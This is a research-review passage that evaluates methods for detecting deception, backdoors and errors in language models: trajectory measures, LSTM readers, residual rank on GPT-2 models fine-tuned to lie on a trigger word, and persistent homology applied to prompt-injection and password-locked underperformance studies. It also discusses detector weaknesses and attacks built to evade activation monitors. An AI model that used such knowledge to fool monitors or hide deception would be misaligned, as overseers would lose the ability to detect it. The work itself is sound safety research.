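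*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) applies the same measures to deception. Anthropic researchers had used linear probes to detect backdoored models almost perfectly, but warned that the clear signal might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Manson goes further and argues that simple linear probes cannot detect deception that develops naturally over a conversation.

The experiment used the same two models. In each prompt, a user asks whether the assistant should disclose an earlier recommendation, and the assistant's simulated private thoughts follow one of five strategies: honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive or malicious. Each model wrote 100 answers per strategy. Three other language models labelled each answer's transparency as low, medium or high, and its type as explanatory, evasive or manipulative.

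Manson scores an answer by adding step length and curvature over all steps, and calls the total semantic surface area. Step length and curvature have incompatible units, so doubling every activation would double the step lengths and halve the curvatures.

Among the answers on which all three labelling models agreed, scores differed strongly between types of answer. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. Where the researcher could calculate it, Cohen's d ranged from 1.02 to 4.15 for Llama and from 0.28 to 1.51 for Gemma. But the less transparent answers generally had lower scores. The table gives Llama's average score at each level of transparency, with the number of answers in brackets. The persuasive strategy had too few answers for this comparison.

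| Strategy | Low transparency | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,418 (21) | 3,056 (4) | 2,490 (9) |
| Strategic | 1,269 (33) | 5,299 (2) | 2,235 (4) |
| Deceptive | 1,276 (40) | 2,971 (5) | 2,396 (2) |
| Malicious | 1,220 (39) | 4,228 (2) | 2,400 (9) |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hiding something takes extra internal work. A simpler explanation is that an open answer that includes an explanation is likely to be longer than an evasive one, so its total has more steps to add up. Manson says the scores were normalised by length, but the published formula is a plain sum, and the paper reports no test on answers of equal length. The total also correlated above 0.99 with both its step-length part and its curvature part, as one would expect if all three mostly tracked the number of steps.

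Manson puts particular weight on Gemma's answers to the honest prompts. With majority labels, chance could easily have produced the difference in scores between transparency levels (p = 0.555). When Manson kept only the unanimous labels, the p-value fell to 0.048. Manson concludes that noisy labels had hidden a real pattern, which is possible, since the labelling models agreed only modestly. However, the new result compares 60 answers of low transparency with just three of medium transparency. It is also one of 20 main tests, with no correction for multiple testing, and about one in 20 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

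Manson didn't run a linear probe on these answers, so the claim that it would miss the deception is untested. Glover's linear probes succeeded on uninstructed deception, which is evidence against the claim, though from other models and scenarios. Manson also acknowledges having no behavioural ground truth. The labels describe the visible text, and anyone could recover them by reading it.

### A network that reads every step

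In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) first tried to pick out correct answers to multiple-choice questions using simple measures such as step length, curvature and total path length. Step length worked best, but no measure was reliable across datasets, even though the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the rules for picking an answer.

They then trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one vector at a time and keeps a running memory. Its input is every step between layers for every token, so a text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces about 1,600 vectors. The LSTM has 4.76 million weights, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe. The model processes each question together with a prepared answer, and the LSTM classifies the answer as correct or incorrect.

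The linear probe reads only the last token at the middle layer. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, first on the training dataset's own test questions and then averaged over the eight other datasets.

| Trained on | Same dataset: probe | Same dataset: LSTM | Other datasets: probe | Other datasets: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 75.3% | 82.2% | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 89.1% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
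| OpenBookQA | 83.2% | 90.8% | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 85.1% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| HellaSwag | 88.6% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| CosmosQA | 81.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Social IQa | 69.3% | 66.2% | 59.2% | 64.9% |

The LSTM transferred better than the probe from every training set, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-14B, it led by 9 to 17 points with each of the three training sets tested. The choice of layer explains little of this gap. For three of the Llama training sets, using the best layer in the upper half of the model would have raised the probe's overall average by only 0.9 to 2.1 points.

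The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 96.9% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, which looks odd because the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the lead in the ARC-Challenge row shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Damirchi and colleagues also ran several controls, which help to explain the gain. The next table shows average accuracy on the other datasets.

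| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last token at the middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, all tokens at the middle layer | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, last token at all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Network that ignores the order of steps | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| LSTM, all tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| LSTM, all tokens and layers, activations instead of steps | 83.6% | 76.6% |

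On a single layer, the LSTM was no better than the linear probe, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its lead. Access to many layers seems to be essential, but reading steps instead of activations was not, at least for these two training sets. The LSTM did transfer better from OpenBookQA when it read steps (76.8%) than when it read activations (69.9%).

The network that ignores order did worse than the full LSTM, and Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the sequence of updates matters. But this network averages over all the steps, so it also discards information about which layer each step came from. A linear probe with separate weights for each layer would keep that information without modelling the shape of the path, but they didn't try one.

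*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with a stricter measure, the share of questions for which the correct answer gets the highest score. The researchers chose the probe's layer using held-out questions. With ARC-Challenge as the training set, the probe now transferred slightly better than the LSTM (64.1% vs. 63.2%). With the other five training sets, the LSTM led by 3 to 13 points. It isn't clear why the ARC-Challenge result changed, since the two studies differ in several details.

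They then added two readers of the activations themselves, at six layers. One replaces the activation with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, and the other keeps its direction and discards its length. Adding both improved transfer by another 7 to 12 points over the LSTM. When each reader was scored separately, the direction reader answered 73.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 59.4% for the LSTM. The LSTM did better on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scoring 60.3% to the direction reader's 53.1%. So an activation's position at a few layers is often more informative than its movement between them. However, the direction reader is still a small neural network, and the researchers didn't compare it with a linear probe on the same six layers.

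Length is a concern here too, because an LSTM that reads every token can learn how long an answer is. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* excludes TriviaQA and HaluEval because picking the shortest answer was right 88.8% and 95.9% of the time. This rule does worse than chance on the remaining datasets, but length could still be a shortcut there, since the correct answers might tend to be the longest.

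### Eleven descriptions of a path

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, used a simpler classifier on features that people can interpret. They recorded the output of the small neural network in each layer at the last token of a multiple-choice question, and kept a running total of these updates. They then computed eleven numbers per layer:

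- **Size:** the length of the update relative to the average, and the share of the total path length covered so far.
- **Local direction:** the cosine between this update and the previous one, one minus that cosine (their measure of curvature), and the cosine between the update and the running total.
- **Relation to the endpoint:** the cosine between the running total and its final value, the cosine between the update and that final value (which appears twice under different names), the size of this cosine when it is negative, and the share of the update perpendicular to the endpoint.
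- **Efficiency:** the length of the running total divided by the length of the path so far.

For a linear classifier, these amount to nine features, because one is a duplicate and the curvature carries the same information as the first cosine. A logistic regression used them, along with the probability the model gave its answer, to predict whether that answer was wrong.

The researchers tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets. They ranked answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the top one, top two and so on, and averaged these rates to get a score, where lower is better. If only the third of four answers is wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, for a score of 14.6 out of 100. If only the last is wrong, the score is 6.3.

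The classifier outperformed the model's own answer probability in 41 of 45 cases. The largest improvement was from 50.5 to 28.7, for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Without the answer probability as an input, the classifier still outperformed it in 35 cases. This is good evidence that the path contains information about errors that the output probability does not.

The study by Eusebi and colleagues is weaker evidence that the shape of the path matters. Its closest control is a neural network that reads the activations from all layers. They write that their classifier matched or beat this network in 24 cases, but in their full results the network had the better score in 35 of 45, with one tie. On HaluSum, which is about summaries, the network did much better for DeepSeek-7B, with a score of 14.8 against 29.3 for the path features. So the path features leave out much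 of what the layers contain. The study did not test a linear probe on the activations.

The features that predicted errors also differed between tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B, errors on HaluSum tended to come with unusually large updates near the output, while errors on CosmosQA came with sideways movement in the middle layers. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each model and task. When they left one dataset out of training, the classifier beat the answer probability in only some cases.

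### Lies and plain errors

A wrong answer can be a lie or an honest mistake, and Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tries to distinguish them. The measure is residual rank, which Nyoma calculates from a matrix with one row per token at each layer:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. They measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, so the residual rank is high if eight directions are not enough to describe the tokens. Nyoma averages the residual rank over the layers. The average ignores the order of the layers, so it doesn't describe a path in the strict sense.

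In the main experiment, Nyoma fine-tuned two GPT-2 models to answer simple questions correctly unless the word "TRIGGER" came first. For comparison, Nyoma trained "naive liars" only on the wrong answers. The residual rank was 0.165 for the smaller model's triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar's identical wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers. The larger model gave similar results. Nyoma concludes that the measure detects a conflict with the model's knowledge.

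The trigger itself is another possible cause, because only the lying prompts contained it and residual rank depends on the number of tokens. A matrix with ten equal singular values has a residual rank of 0.2, while one with 13 has about 0.38. If the questions were short, a few extra tokens could nearly double the score. Putting a meaningless word of the same length before the honest questions would test this. The naive liars may also have kept some correct knowledge from before fine-tuning.

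Nyoma found the same pattern in three chat models without fine-tuning. When a role-play instruction made them lie, the residual rank was higher than for the honest answer on every question (18 of 18, 40 of 40 and 34 of 34). To check the effect of length in the smallest model, Nyoma repeated the word "Note:" in the honest prompts until they were as long as the role-play prompts. The residual rank was still higher for the lie on all 20 questions. But repeated words add similar rows to the matrix, which raise the rank less than a varied instruction would.

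The best control compares a game in which the model invents its own lie with a version of about the same length in which it helps a teammate. The lie scored higher in all 35 pairs from two models. The instructions still differ in meaning, so the measure may reflect the instruction to mislead. Uncertainty is also a confound, because honest mistakes had a higher residual rank than correct answers in the smallest chat model. In Phi-3-mini, however, honest mistakes were clearly separate from lies.

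Residual rank needs no labelled lies, but it does need an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and it assumes that the answer with the higher rank is the lie. It found nothing that a linear probe missed. In the same study, a linear probe on one layer had an AUROC of 1 on role-play lies, including lies about subjects it wasn't trained on. All the lies used the same template, so that probe may also have detected the instruction.

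### The missing comparison

None of the studies compares a path-based detector with a linear probe on the same layers:

| Study | Linear probe on one layer | Linear probe on many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Manson | No | No |
| Damirchi and colleagues | Yes, at the middle layer | No |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | Yes, at the best layer | No, but a small neural network on six layers |
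| Eusebi and colleagues | No | No, but a neural network on all layers |
| Nyoma | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Not for types of lie | Yes, but with no path-based detector to compare |

The closest evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, which compares linear probes with small neural networks on the same six layers. The networks did only slightly better, which suggests that the gains come mainly from access to many layers. But adding layers doesn't always help, since the three-layer probe of Lee, Seo and Lim gave disappointing results.

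The last-token experiment by Damirchi and colleagues would suit this comparison because every input has the same number of activations. A linear probe on all 32 layers would have about 130,000 weights, so it would need a strong penalty on large weights or a reduction in dimension. If the probe matched the LSTM's 73.7% and 76.1%, the gain over one layer would come from linear information spread across the layers. If it fell short, researchers could add step lengths and turning angles to the same probe. If these additions improved its results on new datasets with answers of equal length, that would be the first good evidence that the shape of the path matters.

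## What does persistent homology measure?

Persistent homology turns the distances between points into a record of the clusters, loops and voids they form at every scale. It needs no labels and doesn't assume that any direction in activation space is special. It can therefore detect arrangements that no flat boundary captures. But it ignores where a cloud of points lies, which most linear truth probes depend on.

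### From points to bars

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, use the most common version of the method, the Vietoris–Rips construction:

1. Choose a set of points and a way to measure distance, usually the ordinary straight-line distance.
2. Start at a scale of 0 and increase it. When the scale reaches the distance between two points, connect them with an edge.
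3. Fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its edges are present, and a solid tetrahedron as soon as four points are all connected to each other.
4. Record the scale at which each feature appears (its birth) and the scale at which it disappears (its death).

The features are connected components (groups of points joined by edges), loops (rings of edges around an unfilled gap) and voids (hollow spaces enclosed by triangles). At scale 0, every point is its own component. When an edge joins two components, one of them dies. A loop dies when triangles fill it in. The barcode has one bar per feature, running from birth to death.

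For example, take the four corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| Scale | What happens | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There are only four separate points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | The sides appear; three of them join the components and the last one closes a loop | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | The diagonals appear, and triangles fill in the square | 1 | 0 |

Three components die at scale 1. The remaining one never dies, and researchers usually leave its infinite bar out of their calculations. One loop is born at scale 1 and dies at √2, or about 1.414, so its bar is about 0.414 long. Some researchers grow a ball around each point and record its radius instead of the distance between points, which halves the scale at which components die (*Persistence landscape velocity*, 2026).

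Barcodes can have different numbers of bars, so most classifiers can't use them directly. Fay and colleagues summarise each barcode with 41 numbers, including the average and spread of the births, deaths and bar lengths, the number of bars and their total length. Another is persistent entropy,

E = −Σ p ln p

where p is each bar's share of the total length. Three bars of length 1 have an entropy of 1.10, while bars of length 1, 1 and 4 have an entropy of 0.87. Entropy is therefore high if there are many bars of similar length.

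### Component bars measure spacing

The deaths of components have a simple interpretation. A spanning tree connects all the points without forming a loop, and the minimum spanning tree does so with the least total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the possible edges from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two separate groups. A component dies at exactly these edges, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves. The finite component bars of n points are therefore the n − 1 edge lengths of the tree, and

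average death = total length of the tree / (n − 1)

This average measures how far apart neighbouring points are, and it exists whether or not the cloud has loops or voids. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) note in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* that using only the components amounts to single-linkage clustering, a much older method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups.

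The bars also don't show which points merge. Points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line form a group of three with one outlier, while points at 0, 1, 9 and 10 form two pairs. In both cases, the components die at 1, 1 and 8.

The average death of components was the leading statistic when Fay and colleagues compared normal prompts with manipulated ones. A difference in that number means one group of activations is more spread out than the other. The difference may be real and useful, but the average distance to the nearest neighbour might show it just as well.

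In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) compared loop bars with three simpler measures of the cloud of activations: the position of its centre, its variance and the average distance between points. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both, and tracked the activations for the same 750 prompts during training. The loop bars and the simpler measures all changed quickly early in training, but the simpler measures soon settled down while the loop bars kept changing.

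This suggests that loops contain some extra information, but the comparison is not quite fair. If individual activations keep moving at random, their movements mostly cancel out in an average. But the distance between two barcodes adds up the changes in all the bars, so it can stay high even if the cloud's overall shape is stable.

### What happens when a cloud moves or stretches

Suppose that every true statement's activation equals the activation of a matching false statement plus the same vector u. The distance between any two true statements is then

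|(h₁ + u) − (h₂ + u)| = |h₁ − h₂|

which is the distance between the matching false statements. The two clouds have identical barcodes, although a linear probe could separate them perfectly if u is long enough. Separate barcodes for true and false statements therefore contain no information about a pure mean shift. This is a lot to lose, since the mean shift accounted for most of the signal in the experiments of Lee, Seo and Lim.

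Rotating or reflecting a cloud doesn't change its barcode either. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (Beers, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) proves that the full set of bars can sometimes determine a cloud up to such movements. The result requires at least two more points than there are coordinates, so activations with thousands of coordinates would require thousands of prompts.

Pooling the true and false statements into one cloud lets persistent homology detect a difference between their means in principle, because connecting the two classes may require a long edge. But the effect can be tiny. Suppose activations have 4,000 coordinates, each class scatters evenly in all directions at a distance of 1 from its mean, and the two means are 0.5 apart. Two activations from the same class are then about 1.41 apart, and two from different classes are about 1.50 apart, so one bar in the barcode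 is about 6% longer than the rest. Along the line between the means, however, each class has a standard deviation of only 1/√4,000, or about 0.016, so a linear probe could separate the classes almost perfectly.

By contrast, a difference in spread changes the barcode, although linear probes don't detect it. If the false cloud is a copy of the true one stretched by a factor of three, all its bars are three times as long, though comparing variances would also reveal the difference.

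Loops are more useful when the variances also match. Suppose that true statements lie on a circle of radius 1 and false ones fill a disc of radius √2 around the same centre. The two clouds have the same average and the same covariance, but only the circle has a long loop bar. A kernel probe trained with labels could also learn this difference and then classify individual statements.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, proved that bar length and linear separability can move in opposite directions. They wanted to predict at which layer a steering vector would work best. For about 700 questions, they subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the opposite answer, and scored each layer by the total length of the component bars of these differences. If the class averages stay fixed and the variation within the classes grows by a factor σ, this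 total also grows by σ. A standard measure of separability falls:

D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B is the variation between the classes and W the original variation within them. If B and W are equal, doubling σ doubles the total bar length and lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2.

A long bar is easy to misread. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the longest edge split each cloud of 700 differences into two groups of 350. They trace this split to whether the answer that matched the target behaviour was "Yes" or "No", which depends on the question's wording rather than on the behaviour.

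### Choosing the points

A single activation is a single point, so its barcode consists of one component that never dies, whatever the activation contains. To use persistent homology, researchers need many points, and where they get those points determines what the barcode describes.

| Point cloud | One point | What one barcode describes |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts | The last token's activation for one prompt | A group of prompts |
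| Tokens of one prompt | One token's activation | One prompt |
| Neurons | One coordinate, placed by its values at two layers | One prompt |
| Attention heads | One head, described by its output or its attention weights | One prompt |
| Attention graph | One token, with distances that come from attention weights | One prompt, as one head processes it |

For their clouds of prompts, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations for each condition. A classifier trained on the samples' barcodes decides which condition a whole sample came from. Its score isn't comparable to the score of a linear probe that judges one statement at a time, because even a very weak difference becomes clear when averaged over thousands of examples.

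When the points in the cloud are a text's tokens, each text has its own barcode. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) uses the component bars of these barcodes to identify text written by AI. If a model added the same truth vector to every token, the barcode would stay the same. But Marks and Tegmark found that information about a statement's truth is concentrated at particular tokens, such as the final full stop. Shifting only those tokens changes their distances to the others, so a mean shift could affect this kind of barcode. Longer texts also have more bars, because they have more tokens.

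*Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2026) studied the clouds of vectors that language models produce as they read sentences. The clouds from recurrent networks had a more complex topology than those from GPT-style transformers, and showed a pattern that was common to natural languages but absent from synthetic data. So the shape of a cloud can depend on the type of network as well as on the text.

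Fay and colleagues build two-dimensional neuron clouds, in which each coordinate of the activation is a point with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at another on the vertical axis. For adjacent layers, most points lie close to the diagonal, because a layer usually changes each value only a little. Adding a truth vector moves the points by different amounts, so it can change the barcode. However, the barcode doesn't depend on which neuron each point represents. Suppose that, at both layers, one neuron is 1 and another is 0 for true statements, these values are swapped for false ones, and all other neurons stay the same. A linear probe could easily distinguish the true statements from the false ones, but their clouds, and therefore their barcodes, would be identical.

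The last two options use attention, which runs in parallel units called heads. Each head assigns weights that determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. One can build an attention graph by converting each weight w into a distance of 1 − w, so that the strongest links appear first. If three tokens have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 between them, the distances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Components die at 0.1 and 0.4, and the edge at 0.8 completes a triangle that fills in immediately, so no loop appears. This barcode describes how strongly the head links the tokens, but not what information passes between them. The other option is to treat the heads as points and measure how similarly they behave.

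### Following a loop through the layers

Separate barcodes for each layer don't reveal whether a loop at layer 10 involves the same prompts as a loop at layer 11. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, use zigzag persistence to find out:

1. At each layer, connect every prompt to its four nearest neighbours, judging by the last token's activation, and fill in triangles and tetrahedra as before.
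2. Between each two adjacent layers, insert a step that keeps only the edges and filled shapes present in both.
3. Record the layer at which each feature appears and the layer at which it disappears.

The sequence is called a zigzag because it alternately removes and adds edges. The layer number replaces the distance scale, so a long bar now represents a feature that lasts for many layers. Suppose prompts A, B, C and D form a ring at layers 10 and 11, and A and C also become neighbours at layer 12. The new edge divides the ring into two filled triangles, so the loop born at layer 10 dies at layer 12.

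Gardinazzi and colleagues applied the method to 32-layer Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models. Many loops appeared in the early layers and soon vanished, which showed that the prompts were changing neighbours quickly. Loops that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. The layers after that made only small adjustments, until the last two or three rearranged the prompts again.

Removing blocks of layers gave some support to this division. Without early layers, the models performed close to chance on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while removing layers after the middle did much less damage. But when Gardinazzi and colleagues used the loops to choose which layers to remove, they did only about as well as with simpler measures of layer similarity.

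These experiments used film reviews, general text, mathematics problems and code, so they don't address truth. Nearest-neighbour graphs would also miss more than distance-based barcodes do, because scaling up a cloud of points by a factor of three leaves every point with the same neighbours. Separate zigzag barcodes for true and false statements would therefore miss a uniform difference in spread as well as a mean shift.

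### Small movements and single outliers

Researchers often describe persistent homology as robust to noise because of the stability theorem. In the form given by *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024), it reads

d_b(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y)

The left side is the bottleneck distance, which is the largest difference in birth or death between paired bars when the two barcodes are matched as closely as possible. A bar may also stay unmatched, in which case half its length counts as the difference. On the right, 2 d_GH is the largest change in the distance between any two points under the best possible matching of X with Y.

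If no point moves by more than ε, no distance changes by more than 2ε. Births and deaths therefore change by at most 2ε, and any loop with a bar longer than 4ε survives. If each corner of the unit square moves by at most 0.05, the loop's bar, which starts at 0.414, stays at least 0.214 long. The guarantee is weaker for sums over many bars. Nguyen and colleagues show that the total length of the component bars can change by up to 2(n − 1)ε. If 1,000 points each move by at most 0.01, the total can change by up to about 20, although the average bar length changes by no more than 0.02.

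The theorem limits the effect of small movements of all the points, but a single distant point can still distort the results. Adding a point 99 units from the nearest corner of the square raises the average death of components from 1 to 25.5. The median remains 1, so it is a safer summary in this case.

An outlier in the middle is harder to deal with. If we add a point at the centre of the square, it connects to all four corners at a scale of 0.707. When the sides appear at scale 1, each completes a triangle with the centre that fills in at once, so the loop never appears. *Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels* (2020) shows the same problem with points sampled from a circle, where a few outliers greatly shortened the main loop's bar and created spurious loops.

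Several methods make isolated points less influential. *Robust Topological Inference* (2014) discusses replacing the distance to the nearest data point with a distance that depends on a larger share of the data. *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers* (Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2022) uses a median over groups of data points. Reducing the influence of outliers helps if they are errors, but it could hide a rare kind of deception that shows up in only a few activations.

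### Noise in many dimensions

Even without outliers, persistent homology can fail when points have many coordinates. Damrich and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1, placed them in a space with up to 50 dimensions, and added random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If two points were originally a distance δ apart, the average squared distance between them after adding noise to d coordinates is

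δ² + 2σ²d

The second term grows with every added coordinate, while the first stays the same. The table shows the square root of this average for σ = 0.25.

| Coordinates | Points that started at the same place | Points that started on opposite sides of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| 4,000 | 22.36 | 22.45 |

With 4,000 coordinates, the circle accounts for a difference of only 0.4% in distance. The loop is still in the data, but all the points are about equally far apart, so edges around the circle and edges across it appear at nearly the same scale.

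Damrich and colleagues scored each barcode by the gap between the longest and second-longest loop bars, divided by the longest. In 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the loop disappeared above about 30 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, noise of 0.25 per coordinate moves a typical point by about 1.8, which is more than the circle's radius, so these results don't contradict the stability theorem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) gives a more general mathematical treatment of the problem.

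Damrich and colleagues got considerably better results with distances based on random walks over a graph that connects each point to its nearest neighbours. One of these, effective resistance, depends on how long a walker takes on average to get from one point to another and back. A few stray edges across the circle hardly affect it, because most routes still go around. Effective resistance and a related measure, diffusion distance, recovered the circle at noise levels where the ordinary distance failed. They also did better than the alternatives on six gene-activity datasets known to contain cycles. Both eventually failed as the number of dimensions grew, but they worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as the ordinary distance.

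Reducing the dimensions first with principal component analysis also worked for the circle, but only with about the right number of components. For truth, nobody knows that number in advance, and the directions with the most variation may have more to do with topic or wording than with truth.

The problem is probably less severe for real activations than this example suggests, because their intrinsic dimension is far below their number of coordinates. But other differences between statements, such as subject, length or style, still contribute to the distances and can hide a loop related to truth. A linear probe can use its labels to give these differences little weight, whereas standard persistent homology gives them full weight. The average death of components is easy to measure even when noise hides every loop, but it may then mostly reflect how varied the statements are. Researchers should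 therefore match true and false statements on subject, length and wording before they interpret a difference between their barcodes.

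## Has persistent homology detected falsehood or deception?

Researchers have used persistent homology, sometimes with perfect scores, to detect hidden instructions in prompts, deliberate underperformance, answers that a source text doesn't support, and ambiguous questions. But a model can believe an answer that the source doesn't support, or repeat a source that contradicts what it has learned. Success on these targets therefore doesn't show that the method can read a model's beliefs.

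### Hidden instructions in a prompt

The largest experiment concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in a document that a model will read. Fay and colleagues used more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with a retrieved text. In the "poisoned" examples, the text also contains a second task, taken from collections of harmful requests. The six models were two versions of Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Mixtral-8x7B, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

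The researchers drew 64 samples of clean activations and 64 samples of poisoned ones at each of five layers. Each sample contained 4,096 activations, all from the last token of the prompt. They summarised each sample's barcode with the 41 statistics described earlier, leaving out those that were closely correlated with others. A logistic regression trained on 70% of these summaries correctly classified all the remaining summaries in every model and at every layer tested.

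The most informative statistic was the average death of components, which was higher for poisoned prompts in all six models. Poisoned clouds also tended to have fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. But the smaller Phi-3 model had more loops for poisoned prompts at its last layer, and the number of loops showed no consistent pattern in the largest Llama model. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern "topological compression", although the points in a poisoned cloud are further apart.

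Poisoned activations may be more spread out simply because the poisoned prompts are more varied, since they add many different harmful requests to the original tasks. Adding harmless tasks of similar length and variety to the clean prompts would test this.

### A batch is easier to classify than a single prompt

The topological classifier labels whole batches of 4,096 prompts, which can be easy even if the individual prompts are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed in both classes, with the same standard deviation but slightly different averages. Averaging it over n prompts makes the gap between the classes √n times as large relative to the noise. The table shows the resulting AUROC.

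| Gap between the classes, in standard deviations | Single prompts | Batches of 100 | Batches of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect score on batches is therefore compatible with a signal that would be nearly useless for checking one answer.

Fay and colleagues compare their method with linear classifiers, which, unlike their method, label single activations. They report this comparison for Mistral 7B, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations.

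| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layers 16, 24 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear support vector machine | 88.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 87.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Barcode statistics, on batches | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The linear classifiers did worse when the researchers first compressed the activations to 128 numbers with an autoencoder. Logistic regression then scored as low as 62%, but this mainly shows that the compression discarded useful information.

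Even the weakest result in the table, 87% for logistic regression at layer 1, would be enough to classify batches almost perfectly, because a majority vote over 100 separately classified activations would hardly ever be wrong. So the barcodes have no demonstrated advantage in accuracy, and the linear methods solve the harder problem of classifying single activations.

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the two classes with high accuracy. They present barcodes as a complementary way to describe how the point clouds differ. That is a reasonable use, but the experiment can't show that barcodes detect anything linear probes miss, because the best linear probe makes almost no errors.

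### Do the training and test batches overlap?

The researchers split the barcode summaries into training and test sets, but the batches used to compute them must share many prompts. Sixty-four batches of 4,096 require about 262,000 draws per class, while the dataset has only about 62,000 examples across both classes. With 45 training batches per class drawn at random, at least 95% of the activations in a typical test batch would also appear in some training batch. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on new prompts.

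The overlap probably didn't create the result, though. In a separate check on Mistral 7B, 30 batches per class, each with only 100 activations, were enough for perfect classification at layers 16 and 32, while layer 1 needed more data. If each class has about 31,000 examples, less than 8% of a test batch in that check would also appear in the training batches. Splitting the prompts before drawing batches would remove the doubt, and so would checking that the method can't distinguish two random halves of the clean prompts.

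Fay and colleagues also tried new attacks from a public competition, some of them designed to evade a detector that reads activations. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had four. But the clean barcode had 64 component bars and the attack barcode had 50. A cloud of n separate points produces n − 1 finite component bars, so the attack cloud had fewer distinct points, which could partly explain why it had fewer loops. The average death of components also fell, from 55.4 to 51.7, whereas it had risen in the main experiment. The median still rose, from 56.1 to 58.9, and the researchers attribute the lower average to a few components that merged at very small scales.

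Their analysis of neuron clouds, in which each coordinate of the activation is a point, does give one barcode per prompt. In Mistral 7B, the total length of loop bars was greater for clean prompts in the early layers and for poisoned prompts from about layer 12. In Phi-3, it was greater for clean prompts throughout. These are averages over 1,000 prompts per class, with no score for classifying a single prompt. The total length may still help choose a layer when there are no labels, because the layers where it varied most across all prompts were often those where the classes differed most. The rank correlation between the two was 0.50 in Phi-3, 0.78 in Mistral and 0.93 in the smaller Llama model.

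Another measurement, which doesn't use persistent homology, is more closely related to the model's behaviour. It describes how evenly the activations near a given one spread out in different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than for clean prompts when the model carried out the injected instruction, and less even when it refused. But it was also more even when the model ignored the instruction, so the measurement can't be used to tell whether the attack worked.

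### Models that underperform without a password

The second experiment by Fay and colleagues is more relevant to latent knowledge. They generated 3,347 questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed those that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B couldn't answer. They then fine-tuned both models to answer correctly if the prompt contained a password and incorrectly if it didn't. The resulting models closely resemble the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, with the password in place of "Alice".

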